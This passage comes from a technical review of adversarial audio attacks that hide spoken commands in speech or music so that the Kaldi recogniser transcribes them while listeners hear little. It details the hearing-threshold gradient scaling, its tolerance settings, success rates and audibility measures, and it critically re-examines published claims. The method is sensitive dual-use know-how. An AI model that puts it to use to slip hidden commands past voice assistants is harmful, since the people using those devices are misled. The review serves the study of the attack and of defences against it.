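S is the spectrum of the original recording and M that of the altered one. This formula measures the perturbation relative to the loudest bin of the original, so D is usually negative. The hearing threshold H is on a scale whose loudest bin is at 95 decibels, and adding 95 to D puts both on that scale so that one can be subtracted from the other. A perturbation 65 decibels below the recording's peak is then at 30, which leaves 10 decibels of room below a hearing threshold of 40. Without the conversion, the perturbation would be at −65 and there would appear to be 105 decibels of room.

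On the common scale, the headroom is H − D. Schönherr and colleagues add the tolerance λ and set negative results to zero:

c(t, k) = max(0, H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ)

They then rescale c to run from 0 to 1 over the whole recording, which gives the first scale factor:

u(t, k) = (c(t, k) − min c) / (max c − min c)

They found that u alone did not keep the noise within the thresholds, especially where only very small changes were acceptable. They therefore added a second factor, v, which is the hearing threshold itself rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It depends only on the original recording and stays constant throughout the attack. The gradient that reaches the Fourier transform becomes

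∇X*(t, k) = ∇X(t, k) · u(t, k) · v(t, k)

Both factors apply equally to the real and imaginary parts, so they shrink the change to a bin without altering its phase.

Suppose a bin has a hearing threshold of 40 decibels in an attack where λ is 20. If c runs from 0 to 100 over the recording and the hearing thresholds run from −5 to 85, then v = (40 + 5) / 90 = 0.5. The table shows the effect of increasing the perturbation in this bin.

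| Perturbation | Headroom | c, after adding λ and clipping | u | Share of the gradient that remains (u · v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | +10 dB | 30 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 40 dB | 0 dB | 20 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 50 dB | −10 dB | 10 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 60 dB | −20 dB | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 65 dB | −25 dB | 0 (−5 before clipping) | 0 | 0% |

At 30 decibels, the perturbation is 10 decibels below the hearing threshold, and the bin keeps 15% of its gradient. At the threshold of 40 decibels, the bin still changes, but a little more slowly. It freezes at the extended limit of 60 decibels and stays frozen above that, for example at 65.

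λ sets how many decibels the attack may exceed the hearing thresholds by. Schönherr and colleagues tested values of up to 50, which allows 100,000 times the energy, and considered 20, which allows 100 times, a good compromise between making the command work and limiting the noise. They nevertheless describe λ as letting the attack depart from the thresholds "by small amounts", on the grounds that the thresholds are tight.

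Because of the rescaling, the value of u in one bin depends on the bin with the most room anywhere in the recording. If a nearly untouched bin elsewhere had a c of 200 instead of 100, u in the first row of the table would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, although nothing about the bin in that row had changed. Before the first step there is no perturbation, and D is the logarithm of zero, so the software needs some minimum value to start from.

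The factor v is zero in the bin with the lowest hearing threshold, so that bin receives no gradient of its own, whatever the value of λ. In the other bins, v rises linearly with the threshold in decibels. A bin with a threshold of 85 decibels can hide about 178 times as much amplitude as a bin with a threshold of 40 decibels, but its v is only twice as large. Bins with low thresholds therefore get a larger share of the change than they can hide.

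### Why noise can still exceed the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues write in their abstract that they manipulate the signal "below the thresholds of human perception". In their conference slides, they claim only that the noise stays "mostly" within the hearing thresholds. The weaker claim is closer to what the method can do, because scaling a gradient controls how fast a bin changes but not the level it ends up at.

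The most obvious reason the noise can exceed the hearing threshold is λ. When λ is 20, the bin in the table can go 20 decibels over its threshold. Setting λ to zero removes this allowance, but the noise can still exceed the threshold in other ways.

A scale factor of zero blocks decreases as well as increases in a bin's noise, so if the perturbation there has reached 65 decibels, the attack cannot use that bin's own gradient to lower it. An attacker could instead cut the perturbation back to the limit after every step. Another option is to add a penalty for audible noise to the loss, as Qin and colleagues did against a fully neural recogniser.

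A bin can exceed its limit because a step was too large or because noise spread from other bins. The attack scales each bin separately but ultimately changes the waveform, and Schönherr and colleagues acknowledge that changing one frequency bin affects the bins next to it. With the common Hann window, a steady tone centred on one bin also appears in the bins on either side, only 6 decibels weaker. If the perturbation in the example bin reaches 60 decibels, each neighbour receives about 54. The attack should have frozen a neighbour with a hearing threshold of 30 decibels at 50, so that neighbour is now 4 decibels over its limit and 24 over its threshold.

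Noise also spreads in time because frames overlap. With frames of 25 milliseconds that start 10 milliseconds apart, every sample away from the ends of the recording belongs to two or three frames. A change the attack makes for a loud frame therefore also alters the quieter frame before or after it, even if the quieter frame's scale factors are zero.

The hearing threshold can become outdated during the attack. Schönherr and colleagues calculate it once, from the original recording, but the attack can weaken sounds as well as add them. If it lowers a loud peak by 10 decibels, that peak masks less than the calculation assumes. When Eisenhofer and colleagues later reused the attack, their software updated the hearing thresholds after each batch of steps. Recalculating them from the altered recording would account for weakened maskers, but it would also count noise from earlier steps as a masker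 and therefore allow more noise.

### CommanderSong's simpler limit

CommanderSong, the attack on Kaldi by Yuan and colleagues, also fixes a sequence of states and then uses gradient descent to make the network produce it. The sequence comes from a different place, however. Yuan and colleagues start with a clean recording of the command, either synthetic or spoken by a person, and run it through Kaldi. For each frame they note the number of the state with the highest score, which gives a sequence b. They do the same for the song to get a sequence m, then look for a perturbation δ that brings m closer to b:

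minimise Σ |mᵢ − bᵢ|, subject to |δ(t)| ≤ l for every sample

The formula cannot be exactly what their software computes. State numbers are labels, so the difference between two of them is meaningless. The opening vowel of "Echo" uses states 6383 and 5760, which are 623 apart despite belonging to the same sound. State 6384 is only 1 away from 6383 but could belong to any sound. Also, the highest-scoring state changes in jumps, like the choice of a path in the search, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A working version needs a smooth substitute, and cross-entropy is the natural candidate.

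The timing in b comes from the voice that spoke the command and is unrelated to the song. Yuan and colleagues remove some of the repeated frames because, they write, people typically need six or more frames to make out a phone, while most recognisers need only three or four. Kaldi decoded the opening vowel of "Echo" from eight frames, and cutting these to four would halve the stretch of song that the attacker has to alter for that vowel. The samples that Yuan and colleagues played to listeners lasted about 20 seconds, of which only four or five seconds in the middle had been changed. Schönherr and colleagues' alignment instead covers the whole recording, which gives each sound more time but extends the attack to the entire recording.

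The attacks differ most in how they limit noise. CommanderSong applies the same limit, l, to every sample, whether in a loud chorus or in the silence between two notes. Suppose l is one hundredth of the largest value the file can hold, and a tone at that largest value would play at 95 decibels. The limit then allows a tone of 55 decibels anywhere in the song. A loud chord might mask that tone, but it would be easy to hear in a pause. The advantage of a fixed limit is that software can enforce it exactly by clipping any sample of the perturbation that exceeds l. Schönherr and colleagues' scale factors would allow very little change in the pause, where the hearing threshold is low, but they could not remove noise that had already spread from the chord into the pause.

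## Experiments with files fed directly into Kaldi

Limiting the added noise makes it harder for the attack to change Kaldi's output. To measure this effect, Schönherr and colleagues ran the attack with and without its main parts, fed the altered files directly into the recogniser and compared each transcript with the target sentence.

Apart from the feature extraction, the experiments used Kaldi's standard recipe for the Wall Street Journal corpus, which contains more than 80 hours of people reading newspaper sentences in mostly clean conditions. The dictionary has more than 100,000 words, which gives an attacker a wide choice of targets. The 70 altered speech recordings came from ten speakers in the same corpus. The experiments can therefore show that the attack is possible against a recogniser that the attackers trained themselves, on the kind of speech it was trained on, but not how often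 it would succeed against one trained on noisy speech or phone calls.

Every attack in the main comparison used the same target sentence. The published error rates are consistent with a target of eight words, the length of "Visit evil dot net and install the backdoor", an example from Schönherr and colleagues' conference slides. If the target was eight words long, there are 560 reference words across the 70 recordings, and the percentages can be converted into word error counts.

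### The cost of the hearing threshold

The table shows the results after 500 steps of gradient descent, with the recording either divided equally among the target's states or matched to them by forced alignment.

| Version of the attack | WER | Word errors (of 560 words) |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing threshold, equal division | 1.43% | 8 |
| Hearing threshold with λ = 20, equal division | 64.29% | 360 |
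| Hearing threshold with λ = 20, forced alignment | 36.43% | 204 |

Without a limit on noise, the attack almost always works, though Schönherr and colleagues call the result clearly perceptible. Limiting the noise with the hearing threshold multiplies the errors by 45, to 360, even with a tolerance of 20 decibels. Forced alignment then removes 156 of these errors and also reduces the noise, according to the team's numerical measure of audibility.

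Forced alignment helped at every λ tested except 0, where the WER was very high either way. It seems to matter only when the hearing threshold tightly limits how much the attack can change the audio. Without a hearing threshold, forced alignment gave a WER of 2.14%, or 12 errors, slightly more than equal division.

WER counts word errors across all the recordings, so a WER of 36% does not show how many attacks succeeded. The 204 errors could be 17 in each of 12 recordings, leaving 58 perfect attacks, or three in each of 68 recordings, leaving two. This matters to an attacker because a voice assistant may not act on a command with three wrong words.

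### Trading errors against noise

Schönherr and colleagues then varied λ, doubled the number of steps and added music. They report 72 speech and 70 music recordings in the test sets in one place, but 70 speech and 72 music recordings in another. The error rates fit the second version. The table shows the WER in per cent.

| λ | Speech, 500 steps | Speech, 1,000 steps | Music, 500 steps | Music, 1,000 steps |
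|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.14 | 1.79 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 50 dB | 6.96 | 3.93 | 8.16 | 10.07 |
| 40 dB | 11.07 | 5.00 | 13.89 | 9.55 |
| 30 dB | 16.43 | 7.50 | 22.74 | 15.10 |
| 20 dB | 36.43 | 22.32 | 31.77 | 31.60 |
| 10 dB | 92.69 | 76.96 | 60.07 | 56.42 |
| 0 dB | 138.21 | 128.93 | 77.08 | 77.60 |

For speech, the WER rises most steeply when λ drops from 20 to 10 decibels, going from 36% to 93%. More steps help most when λ is large. At 40 decibels they cut the speech WER by more than half, but at 0 they barely change it. With music, the extra steps sometimes make the transcript slightly worse. Schönherr and colleagues mention this for attacks with no threshold and for λ = 50, and the table contains a third case at λ = 0, a difference of only three words.

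At λ = 0, the WER is 77% for music and 138% for speech, but much of this difference may come from how the WER counts errors rather than from music being easier to attack. A failed attack on speech can return an original sentence of 20 words. Compared with the eight-word target, that is up to 20 errors, or a WER of 250%. Kaldi finds few words in recordings without speech. In the conference slides, it transcribes two unaltered recordings, apparently not speech, as "Alan a nine month uncertain" and "Judge fish". An output of eight words or fewer can produce at most eight errors, so a failed attack on such a recording has a WER of at most 100%.

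If no music transcript had more than eight words, the 444 errors at λ = 0 would mean that at least 56 of the 72 attacks failed. The success rate for speech at the same setting could be higher despite an average WER of 138%, which is about what would result if 45% of the attacks were perfect and the rest produced 20 errors each. The WER alone therefore doesn't show which kind of recording is easier to attack.

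### How much text fits into a recording

The length of the target also affects the WER. Schönherr and colleagues varied the phone rate, the number of target phones per second of audio, and made 200 altered files at each rate from speech recordings, with λ = 20 and 500 steps. The WER was lowest at about 4 phones per second and was clearly higher at faster rates. Slower rates made no significant difference, but they require longer recordings, which take longer to process.

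Four phones per second is slow compared with the speaker in the airline recording, who says roughly 110 phones in 11 seconds, or 10 per second. An attacker therefore needs a recording about two and a half times as long as it would take to say the command aloud. The camera command has about 40 phones, so it needs a recording of about 10 seconds.

Kaldi uses three states per phone, each lasting at least one 10-millisecond frame, so about 33 phones could fit into a second. The practical limit is much lower, probably because the network takes several frames as input at once. At 4 phones per second, each phone gets 25 frames, so most of the frames around any given one belong to the same phone. At 20 phones per second, each gets only five, and a change that helps one phone may interfere with the next.

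Running 500 steps on a ten-second file took less than two minutes on a six-core desktop processor. CommanderSong, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, took an average of 1.0 to 1.9 hours per command on a server with a graphics processor. The two attacks ran on different machines and different Kaldi models, so these times are only a rough guide to which method is faster.

### Where the 98% comes from

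The hiding study's abstract reports success "in up to 98% of cases", a figure from a separate experiment that gave the attack more chances. For each attempt, Schönherr and colleagues chose a random recording and one of 120 target texts. If the pair required more than 6 phones per second, they chose another recording. They ran the attack in batches of 100 steps, checking the transcript after each batch, until Kaldi output the exact target or the attack reached 5,000 steps. They made 100 attempts with speech and 100 with music at each of three λ values (0, 20 and 40).

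The highest of the six success rates was 98%, for speech at λ = 40, where two attempts failed. The lowest was 91%, for music at λ = 0, where nine failed. The lower rate is arguably the more impressive result, because λ = 0 is the strictest setting.

The abstract also gives the 98% alongside a computing time of less than two minutes, but that time is for 500 steps. At the same speed, an attempt that used all 5,000 would take up to 20 minutes, though many attempts finished much sooner. Schönherr and colleagues advise against using more than 500 steps because each step can add noise. For the same reason, they recommend raising λ rather than running many steps at λ = 0.

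A success rate of at least 91% at λ = 0 seems hard to reconcile with a speech WER of 129% after 1,000 steps at the same setting. A few failures with long transcripts can dominate an average WER, but that explains only part of the discrepancy. If only 9% of attacks failed, each failure would need more than 100 errors to produce that average.

The conditions must therefore account for most of the gap. An attempt could run five times as long as in the main experiment. It also ended at the first correct transcript, whereas the main experiment always ran the full number of steps, even if Kaldi had output the target earlier but no longer did at the end. The limit of 6 phones per second excluded difficult pairs. The main test set may have contained many of these, because some Wall Street Journal sentences are as short as "But I have to live with myself", which leaves little room for an eight-word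 target.

The targets may also have been shorter than the eight-word target in the main experiment. Those in the listening test include "Winter is coming" and "The cake is a lie". If the 120 texts were similarly short, many of the attempts had fewer words to hide.

The 98% is therefore a narrower result than the abstract suggests. It measures how often the attack eventually works when the recording is long enough and the attacker accepts a large λ. Those conditions are realistic for an attacker who can choose the recording and wait, but the figure is less informative about hiding a particular command in a particular recording.

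### CommanderSong's 100%

Yuan and colleagues report an even higher success rate, 100% for every command. They combined 12 commands, such as "Echo open the front door", with 26 songs and fed the results directly into the ASpIRE model of Kaldi.

Their measure is more lenient than the one Schönherr and colleagues used for the 98% figure, which counted an attempt as successful only if the whole transcript matched the target. It divides the number of correctly recognised command words by the number of words in the command, so extra words, such as lyrics transcribed before or after the command, do not lower the score.

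It is also unclear which attempts the 100% covers. Yuan and colleagues write that they put each command into each song, which would make 312 files, but they report only "more than 200". If they left out failed attempts, the true rate is lower. CommanderSong also did not use a hearing threshold, so the fairest comparison is with the hiding attack's results without one, where the WER for music was about 1%. Both studies show that an attacker with full knowledge of a Kaldi model can make it output a chosen command from a song. Yuan and colleagues also fed several of their files to DeepSpeech, a fully neural recogniser, which transcribed none of them as the command.

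### The 2021 re-run

Eisenhofer and colleagues repeated the hiding attack on an ordinary Kaldi system as a baseline for testing their own hardened recogniser. They used the same Wall Street Journal recipe and 50 speech recordings of about five seconds each, all with the target "Send secret financial report", or about 4.8 phones per second. They chose the recordings and the target to be easy for the attacker, allowed up to 2,000 steps, and counted only exact transcripts as successes.

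They also tried four learning rates. The table shows how many of the 50 attacks succeeded. (Their own table prints the second rate as 0.01, but their text gives 0.1.)

| Learning rate | Without hiding | With hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 23 |
| 1 | 50 | 16 |
| Success with at least one rate | 50 | 37 |

Without hiding, the attack almost always succeeds, which agrees with the 2018 results. With hiding, it succeeds on 74% of the recordings if the attacker tries all four rates, but on only 34% at 0.05, the rate that Schönherr and colleagues used. No single rate works for more than 28 recordings, so a rate that fails on one recording may work on another. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that at low rates the attack generally adds less noise but gets stuck more often.

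The success rate with hiding is well below the 91% to 98% reported in 2018, even though the conditions were meant to be easy. Schönherr, Kolossa and Holz worked on both studies, so this is not an outside replication contradicting the original. The difference shows that the success rate depends heavily on settings that the headline figure doesn't reflect.

The results for other sounds are much worse for the attacker:

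| Recording | Without hiding | With hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Birdsong | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Music | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

These figures also count a recording as a success if any of the four learning rates worked.

### Is music or birdsong a good choice?

In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues advised attackers to use music or sounds such as birdsong. They reasoned that an attack on speech also has to obscure the original words, which typically takes a larger perturbation. Their evidence was mainly about audibility. Music scored better on their noise measure, and listeners rated one bird recording almost as highly as the original. They published no success rate for birdsong.

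Their own data already gave some reason to doubt that music is easier to attack. With a λ of 30 or more, the WER was higher for music than for speech, even though a failed attack usually adds fewer errors for music than for speech. The lowest of the six success rates was also for music. But a drop from 91% to 6% is far too large to be chance, and the differences between the studies only partly explain it.

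The lower cap on steps is probably not the main cause. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that 2,000 steps were enough for the attack on speech to converge, and Schönherr and colleagues write that attacks at λ = 0 may need 500 or 1,000. The re-run also tried four learning rates where the original used one, which should have helped it.

The target sentence might matter more. The re-run used a single target, so any difficulty with that sentence affects all 50 attacks, while the 2018 experiment averaged over many targets. But Kaldi output the target sentence for nearly all the music and bird recordings when the hearing threshold was not applied, so if the sentence causes difficulty, it does so only in combination with the threshold.

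Eisenhofer and colleagues do not report which λ they used. Their published software lets the user set it. A strict value would reduce the success rate but would not be the whole explanation, because the 2018 attack succeeded on 91% of music attempts even at λ = 0. The software also repeatedly updates the hearing threshold, which may have left less room for adversarial noise wherever the attack had weakened a masker.

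The recordings may be the most important difference. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that their music varies more in energy than their speech. The attack slows down wherever the hearing threshold is low, so long quiet passages would be hard to change. Much of birdsong lies above 2 kilohertz, and masking spreads mainly upwards in frequency, so birdsong masks little at the lower frequencies that distinguish many vowels. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

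A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose the recording. If 6% of songs work and the attempts are independent, trying 48 songs gives a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs a particular song, such as one that a radio station is about to play, cannot switch to other songs.

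## Numerical measures of audibility

Word error rates show how often Kaldi outputs the attacker's sentence, but not how much noise a listener would hear. Listening tests take time, so researchers usually start with a measure that software can calculate from the original and altered recordings. Some of these measures only reflect how much sound the attack added. Others are based on a model of hearing or predict how people would rate the result.

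### Energy and peak level

SNR pools energy over the whole recording, so a loud passage can make up for noise in a quiet one. Segmental SNR reduces this problem by calculating the ratio in short segments and averaging the results in decibels:

segmental SNR = (1 / K) · Σ 10 · log₁₀(energy of the original in segment k / energy of the perturbation in segment k)

K is the number of segments, which last 16 milliseconds in the work of Eisenhofer and colleagues.

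Suppose a recording has a loud segment with an energy of 10,000 and a quiet one with an energy of 1. A perturbation with an energy of 10 in each segment has an SNR of 27 dB but a segmental SNR of 10 dB, the average of 30 and −10. If the attacker moves almost all the noise into the loud segment, leaving 0.1 in the quiet one, the SNR stays at 27 dB and the segmental SNR rises to 18.5 dB. Neither measure accounts for frequency, so a hiss and a hum with the same energy in each segment get the same score.

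A negative segmental SNR does not always mean that the noise has more energy than the recording, although Eisenhofer and colleagues interpret it that way. If a recording has one segment with an energy of 10,000 and four with an energy of 1, and the noise has an energy of 10 in each segment, the segmental SNR is −2 decibels, but the recording has about 200 times the energy of the noise.

When Eisenhofer and colleagues re-ran the attack on Kaldi in 2021, hiding raised the average segmental SNR from 5.8 to 13.5 decibels at a learning rate of 0.05. These averages cover only successful attacks, which included all 50 recordings without hiding but only 17 with it. When they took each recording's least noisy success across four learning rates, the attack with hiding succeeded on 37 recordings and its average fell to 8.7 decibels. The 20 additional recordings must have averaged at most 4.7 decibels,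 which is below the average without hiding. Much of the apparent gain at 0.05 may therefore come from leaving out the difficult recordings.

Maximum amplitude, a simpler measure, is the largest absolute sample value in the perturbation. CommanderSong limits this value. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a study of defences, also expresses it in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. For comparison, the paper puts the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room at about 31 decibels.

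A single click and a continuous buzz can have the same maximum amplitude. This measure can also rank the wrong attack as quieter. According to Hussain and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner allowed a maximum of 100 on the 16-bit scale, which runs to about 32,768, while Qin and colleagues allowed 400. By this measure, Qin and colleagues' attack, which was designed around human hearing, may be 12 decibels louder than Carlini and Wagner's, which ignores it.

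### Counting noise above the hearing threshold

Schönherr and colleagues wanted a measure that counted only audible noise, so they compared the perturbation with the hearing threshold in every time-frequency bin. Their score, φ, is meant to be the average excess:

φ = (1 / B) · Σ max(0, D − H)

D and H are again the levels of the perturbation and the hearing threshold, and B is the number of bins. A bin where the perturbation is 10 decibels above the threshold adds 10 to the sum, and a bin where it is below the threshold adds nothing.

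The published definition of φ has the wrong sign. It sums the positive values of H − D as if they were the excess over the threshold, but H − D is the headroom, which is positive when the perturbation is below the threshold. Taken literally, φ would measure unused headroom, and a quieter perturbation would get a higher score. Schönherr and colleagues made this mistake in both their 2018 preprint and the final NDSS version, although in both they correctly explain elsewhere that a negative value means the noise has crossed the threshold.

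The published scores make sense only if they measure how far the distortion, D, exceeds the hearing threshold, H. They are highest when no hearing threshold limits the attack and lowest when the tolerance λ is zero. The software therefore almost certainly calculated D − H, and the mistake is probably only in the text.

The table gives φ after 500 steps and the SNRs that Schönherr and colleagues report for some of the same settings. A lower φ and a higher SNR are better.

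| Attack | φ, speech (dB) | φ, music (dB) | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing threshold | 10.11 | 4.92 | 15.88 |
| λ = 50 | 6.67 | 3.92 | not reported |
| λ = 40 | 6.53 | 3.56 | 17.93 |
| λ = 30 | 5.88 | 3.53 | not reported |
| λ = 20 | 5.49 | 3.39 | 21.76 |
| λ = 10 | 4.70 | 2.98 | not reported |
| λ = 0 | 3.05 | 2.02 | 19.38 |
| CommanderSong | not reported | not reported | 15.32 |

For speech, the hearing threshold cuts φ by almost half at λ = 20 and by 70% at λ = 0. Nearly half of the total reduction is already present with a tolerance of 50 decibels. Such a loose limit can rarely stop a bin from changing, so the likely cause is the attack's second scale factor, which steers changes towards bins with high thresholds at every λ.

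Forced alignment also lowers φ, from 7.04 to 5.49 at λ = 20. Running 1,000 steps instead of 500 raises φ for speech at every setting, for example from 5.49 to 6.46 at λ = 20, which supports the advice to stop early.

At λ = 0, the attack is not supposed to exceed the threshold at all, yet φ is 3.05 decibels. So some noise does exceed it, but φ does not show by how much in any given bin. Every bin could be about 3 decibels over, or a tenth of them could be about 30 decibels over and the rest not at all.

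The difference matters because φ averages decibels. An excess of 1 decibel in every bin gives a φ of 1.0, while an excess of 60 decibels in 1% of the bins gives only 0.6, even though it could be a loud crackle. Noise also does not become audible at any particular value of φ. Schönherr and colleagues call the noise "clearly perceptible" based on a φ of 11.62, but they do not derive a cut-off from listeners' ratings.

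### When the measures disagree

φ ranks λ = 0 ahead of λ = 20, with 3.05 decibels against 5.49. SNR ranks them the other way round, with 19.38 against 21.76, so the λ = 0 files contain about 1.7 times as much noise energy relative to the recording. Schönherr and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures do not always agree.

A recording with just two bins is enough to produce such a conflict. Suppose the hearing threshold is 70 decibels in one and 30 in the other:

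| Perturbation | Bin with threshold of 70 dB | Bin with threshold of 30 dB | Total level | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 dB | 28 dB | 68.0 dB | 0 |
| B | 60 dB | 45 dB | 60.1 dB | 7.5 dB |

Perturbation A has more energy than perturbation B, but all of it is below the hearing threshold. B's SNR is 7.9 dB higher, yet the hearing model predicts that only B is audible. An attack at λ = 0 should look more like A, because its noise has to be where the recording is loud.

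The published averages cover different files, so they do not test this explanation cleanly. The φ averages include every file in the test set, including the many failed attacks at λ = 0, while the SNR averages include only successful attacks. Successful attacks at λ = 0 may also have needed more steps, each of which can add noise. In the team's listening test, λ = 0 received slightly higher average ratings than λ = 20, which agrees with φ.

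Schönherr and colleagues also use SNR to compare their attack with CommanderSong. With λ = 20, their SNR is 6.4 decibels higher, so their noise has less than a quarter as much energy relative to the recording as CommanderSong's. Without hearing thresholds, the difference is only 0.6 decibels, which is too small to mean much when the recordings, commands and Kaldi models all differ. SNR also depends on how much unaltered sound the calculation includes. If an attacker alters five seconds of a 20-second clip, the SNR over the whole clip is about 6 decibels higher than over the altered part, provided the music is equally loud throughout.

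### Scores for speech quality and intelligibility

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts the average rating that listeners would give a degraded recording. The International Telecommunication Union standardised it in 2001 for telephone systems. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software first matches the degraded recording and the original in level and timing, then converts both into a representation based on hearing. It adds up the differences over time and frequency and maps the total to a rating. The union has since withdrawn the standard in favour of its successor, POLQA, but PESQ remains the usual measure in research on removing noise from speech. Some descriptions give its scale as 1 to 5, others as about −0.5 to 4.5.

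STOI, or short-time objective intelligibility, estimates how well people can understand the words. *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement for Direct Evaluation Metrics Optimization* (2017) describes the calculation, which removes silent frames, because they do not contribute to intelligibility, and divides the rest into 15 frequency bands centred between 150 hertz and about 4.3 kilohertz. In each band, it correlates the rise and fall of the clean sound with that of the altered sound over 384 milliseconds. The score is the average of these correlations, and 1 is the best possible.

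STOI is a poor test of whether a perturbation is audible. It discards the pauses, where faint noise is easiest to hear, and excludes frequencies above about 5 kilohertz, although Kaldi's recordings extend to 8 kilohertz. Steady hiss also has little effect on the correlation STOI computes, because adding a constant to a curve does not change its shape.

In *TransferBreaker* (October 2026), Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues attacked fully neural recognisers to make their transcripts inaccurate, without aiming for a target sentence or using hearing thresholds. They kept the SNR at 27 decibels or more, which limits the noise to about 1/500 of the speech's energy. About four hours of altered Polish speech had a STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0.

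Nafez and colleagues' SNR is 5 decibels better than the best average for the hiding attack on Kaldi, but they describe the noise as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses, and they attribute most of the loss in PESQ to it. The hiss can be audible because it is spread evenly over time, so it is as strong in the pauses as during the words.

### Scoring an attack with its own hearing model

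φ has a deeper problem than its sign. It uses the same hearing thresholds that guided the attack, so it cannot detect errors in them. Suppose the model overestimates masking by 10 decibels in the gaps between a vowel's harmonics. The attack makes larger changes there because the model permits them, and φ counts the noise as inaudible for the same reason. A listener might hear all of it. The same applies to the playback volume that the model assumes. A low φ is therefore good evidence that the software kept the perturbation close to the calculated thresholds, but much weaker evidence that people will not hear it.

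In speech enhancement, the removal of noise from speech, optimising for a score can raise it while making the audio sound worse to people. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues trained a neural network solely to maximise PESQ. The network raised the average PESQ score of noisy recordings from 1.97 to 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. But ten audio experts rated its output below the unprocessed recordings, probably because of high-pitched artefacts. The output also scored only 1.46 on POLQA, a measure the network had not been trained on.

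Another of their experiments is closer to an attack on a recogniser. They used gradient descent to raise the PESQ score of a noisy recording, with every sample free to change. Over six recordings, the average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The resulting files contained distortion and noise components stronger than in the originals.

Training on PESQ can also reduce sound quality when it is combined with other objectives, as De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* In one model, a strong PESQ term raised the PESQ score from 2.91 to 3.73 but lowered segmental SNR from 10.2 to 5.5 decibels. Twelve audio experts compared recordings in pairs and generally preferred the models trained without PESQ.

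The hiding attack on Kaldi is less prone to this problem than a network trained on PESQ alone, because it uses the hearing threshold to scale its steps and does not directly minimise φ. The SNR, which plays no part in the optimisation, is also higher with hearing thresholds than without them. This is independent evidence that the successful files contain less noise, but it does not show that the remaining noise is inaudible.

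### How well the measures match human judgement

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared several measures with human ratings. They altered ten-second music clips in six ways to make 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. Two hundred volunteers rated the pairs for similarity on a five-point scale, and each pair received at least five ratings. In a second test, the volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original.

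Liu and colleagues then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The existing measures' correlations with the five-point ratings ranged from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for a distance between features from MERT, a neural network trained on music. The table shows some of the correlations with the forced choices.

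| Measure | Correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Distance between MERT features | 0.44 |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | 0.65 |

PEMO-Q barely outperforms SNR, so including a model of hearing does not guarantee a good match with listeners. The study did not test φ.

The low figure for SNR is partly due to the alterations Liu and colleagues chose. They added three kinds of noise, but they also changed pitch, speed and dynamic range. A slight change of speed shifts the waveform out of step with the original, which sharply lowers the SNR even if the music sounds almost the same. An attack that only adds sound does not cause this misalignment. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 study of attacks on speaker recognition, found that ratings of speech with added noise improved steadily as the noise became quieter. SNR may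 therefore rank different levels of one noise well but fail to compare different kinds of alteration.

The 0.65 for Liu and colleagues' own model may not hold for hidden commands either. They trained and tested the model on the same six kinds of alteration, none of which came from an attack that used gradient descent to fit noise under a hearing threshold.

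## What listening tests found

When researchers call a command hidden, they may mean that listeners cannot make out its words, that they notice nothing odd about the recording, or that they cannot tell it from the original. Each claim is harder to meet than the last. A loud hiss over a news report might contain no words that listeners could hear, but they would notice the hiss and could tell the recording from the original. For a song on the radio, the second claim is usually the one that matters, because listeners have no original to compare it with.

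### Understanding the hidden sentence

Schönherr and colleagues tested their attack on 22 people at their university, who wore headphones in a soundproof room and typed the words they understood. Listeners could replay each of the 21 recordings as often as they liked. Nine recordings were originals, nine contained a command that Kaldi had recognised, and three contained only the perturbation. The altered recordings used λ values of 0, 20 and 40.

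The listeners' WER, measured against the words spoken, was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones. Both figures are high because the sentences came from the Wall Street Journal and none of the listeners was a native English speaker. The comparison suggests that the perturbation hardly affected how well people understood the original speech. It can't show whether they heard the perturbation, since a person can transcribe a sentence perfectly through audible noise.

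The same transcripts had a WER far above 100% when compared with the hidden target sentence, and the only matching words were short, common ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original speech. Nobody reported any speech in the recordings of the perturbation alone, which is more convincing evidence because nothing was masking the perturbation. Native speakers might do better, as people usually find it harder to pick words out of noise in a second language.

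Listeners can fail to identify a hidden phrase even when they know the audio contains a voice. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested six files that were meant to work when played aloud in a room, and 25 people listened to each one online. After the listeners had heard a file once, the researchers told them it contained a voice. They later showed the listeners eight phrases and asked which one was in the file. For five of the six files, one or two of the 25 listeners chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from random guessing.

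In other attacks, some of the hidden words have been intelligible. When Yuan and colleagues used silence instead of a song as the carrier, they found that the result sounded much like the command. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack on recognisers whose internals the attacker does not know. When listeners tried to write down the hidden commands, their average word error rate was 94% over loudspeakers but 72% over headphones, so headphone users caught some of the words. For the hiding attack on Kaldi, however, all the available evidence supports the claim that listeners cannot understand the command.

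### Noticing something odd

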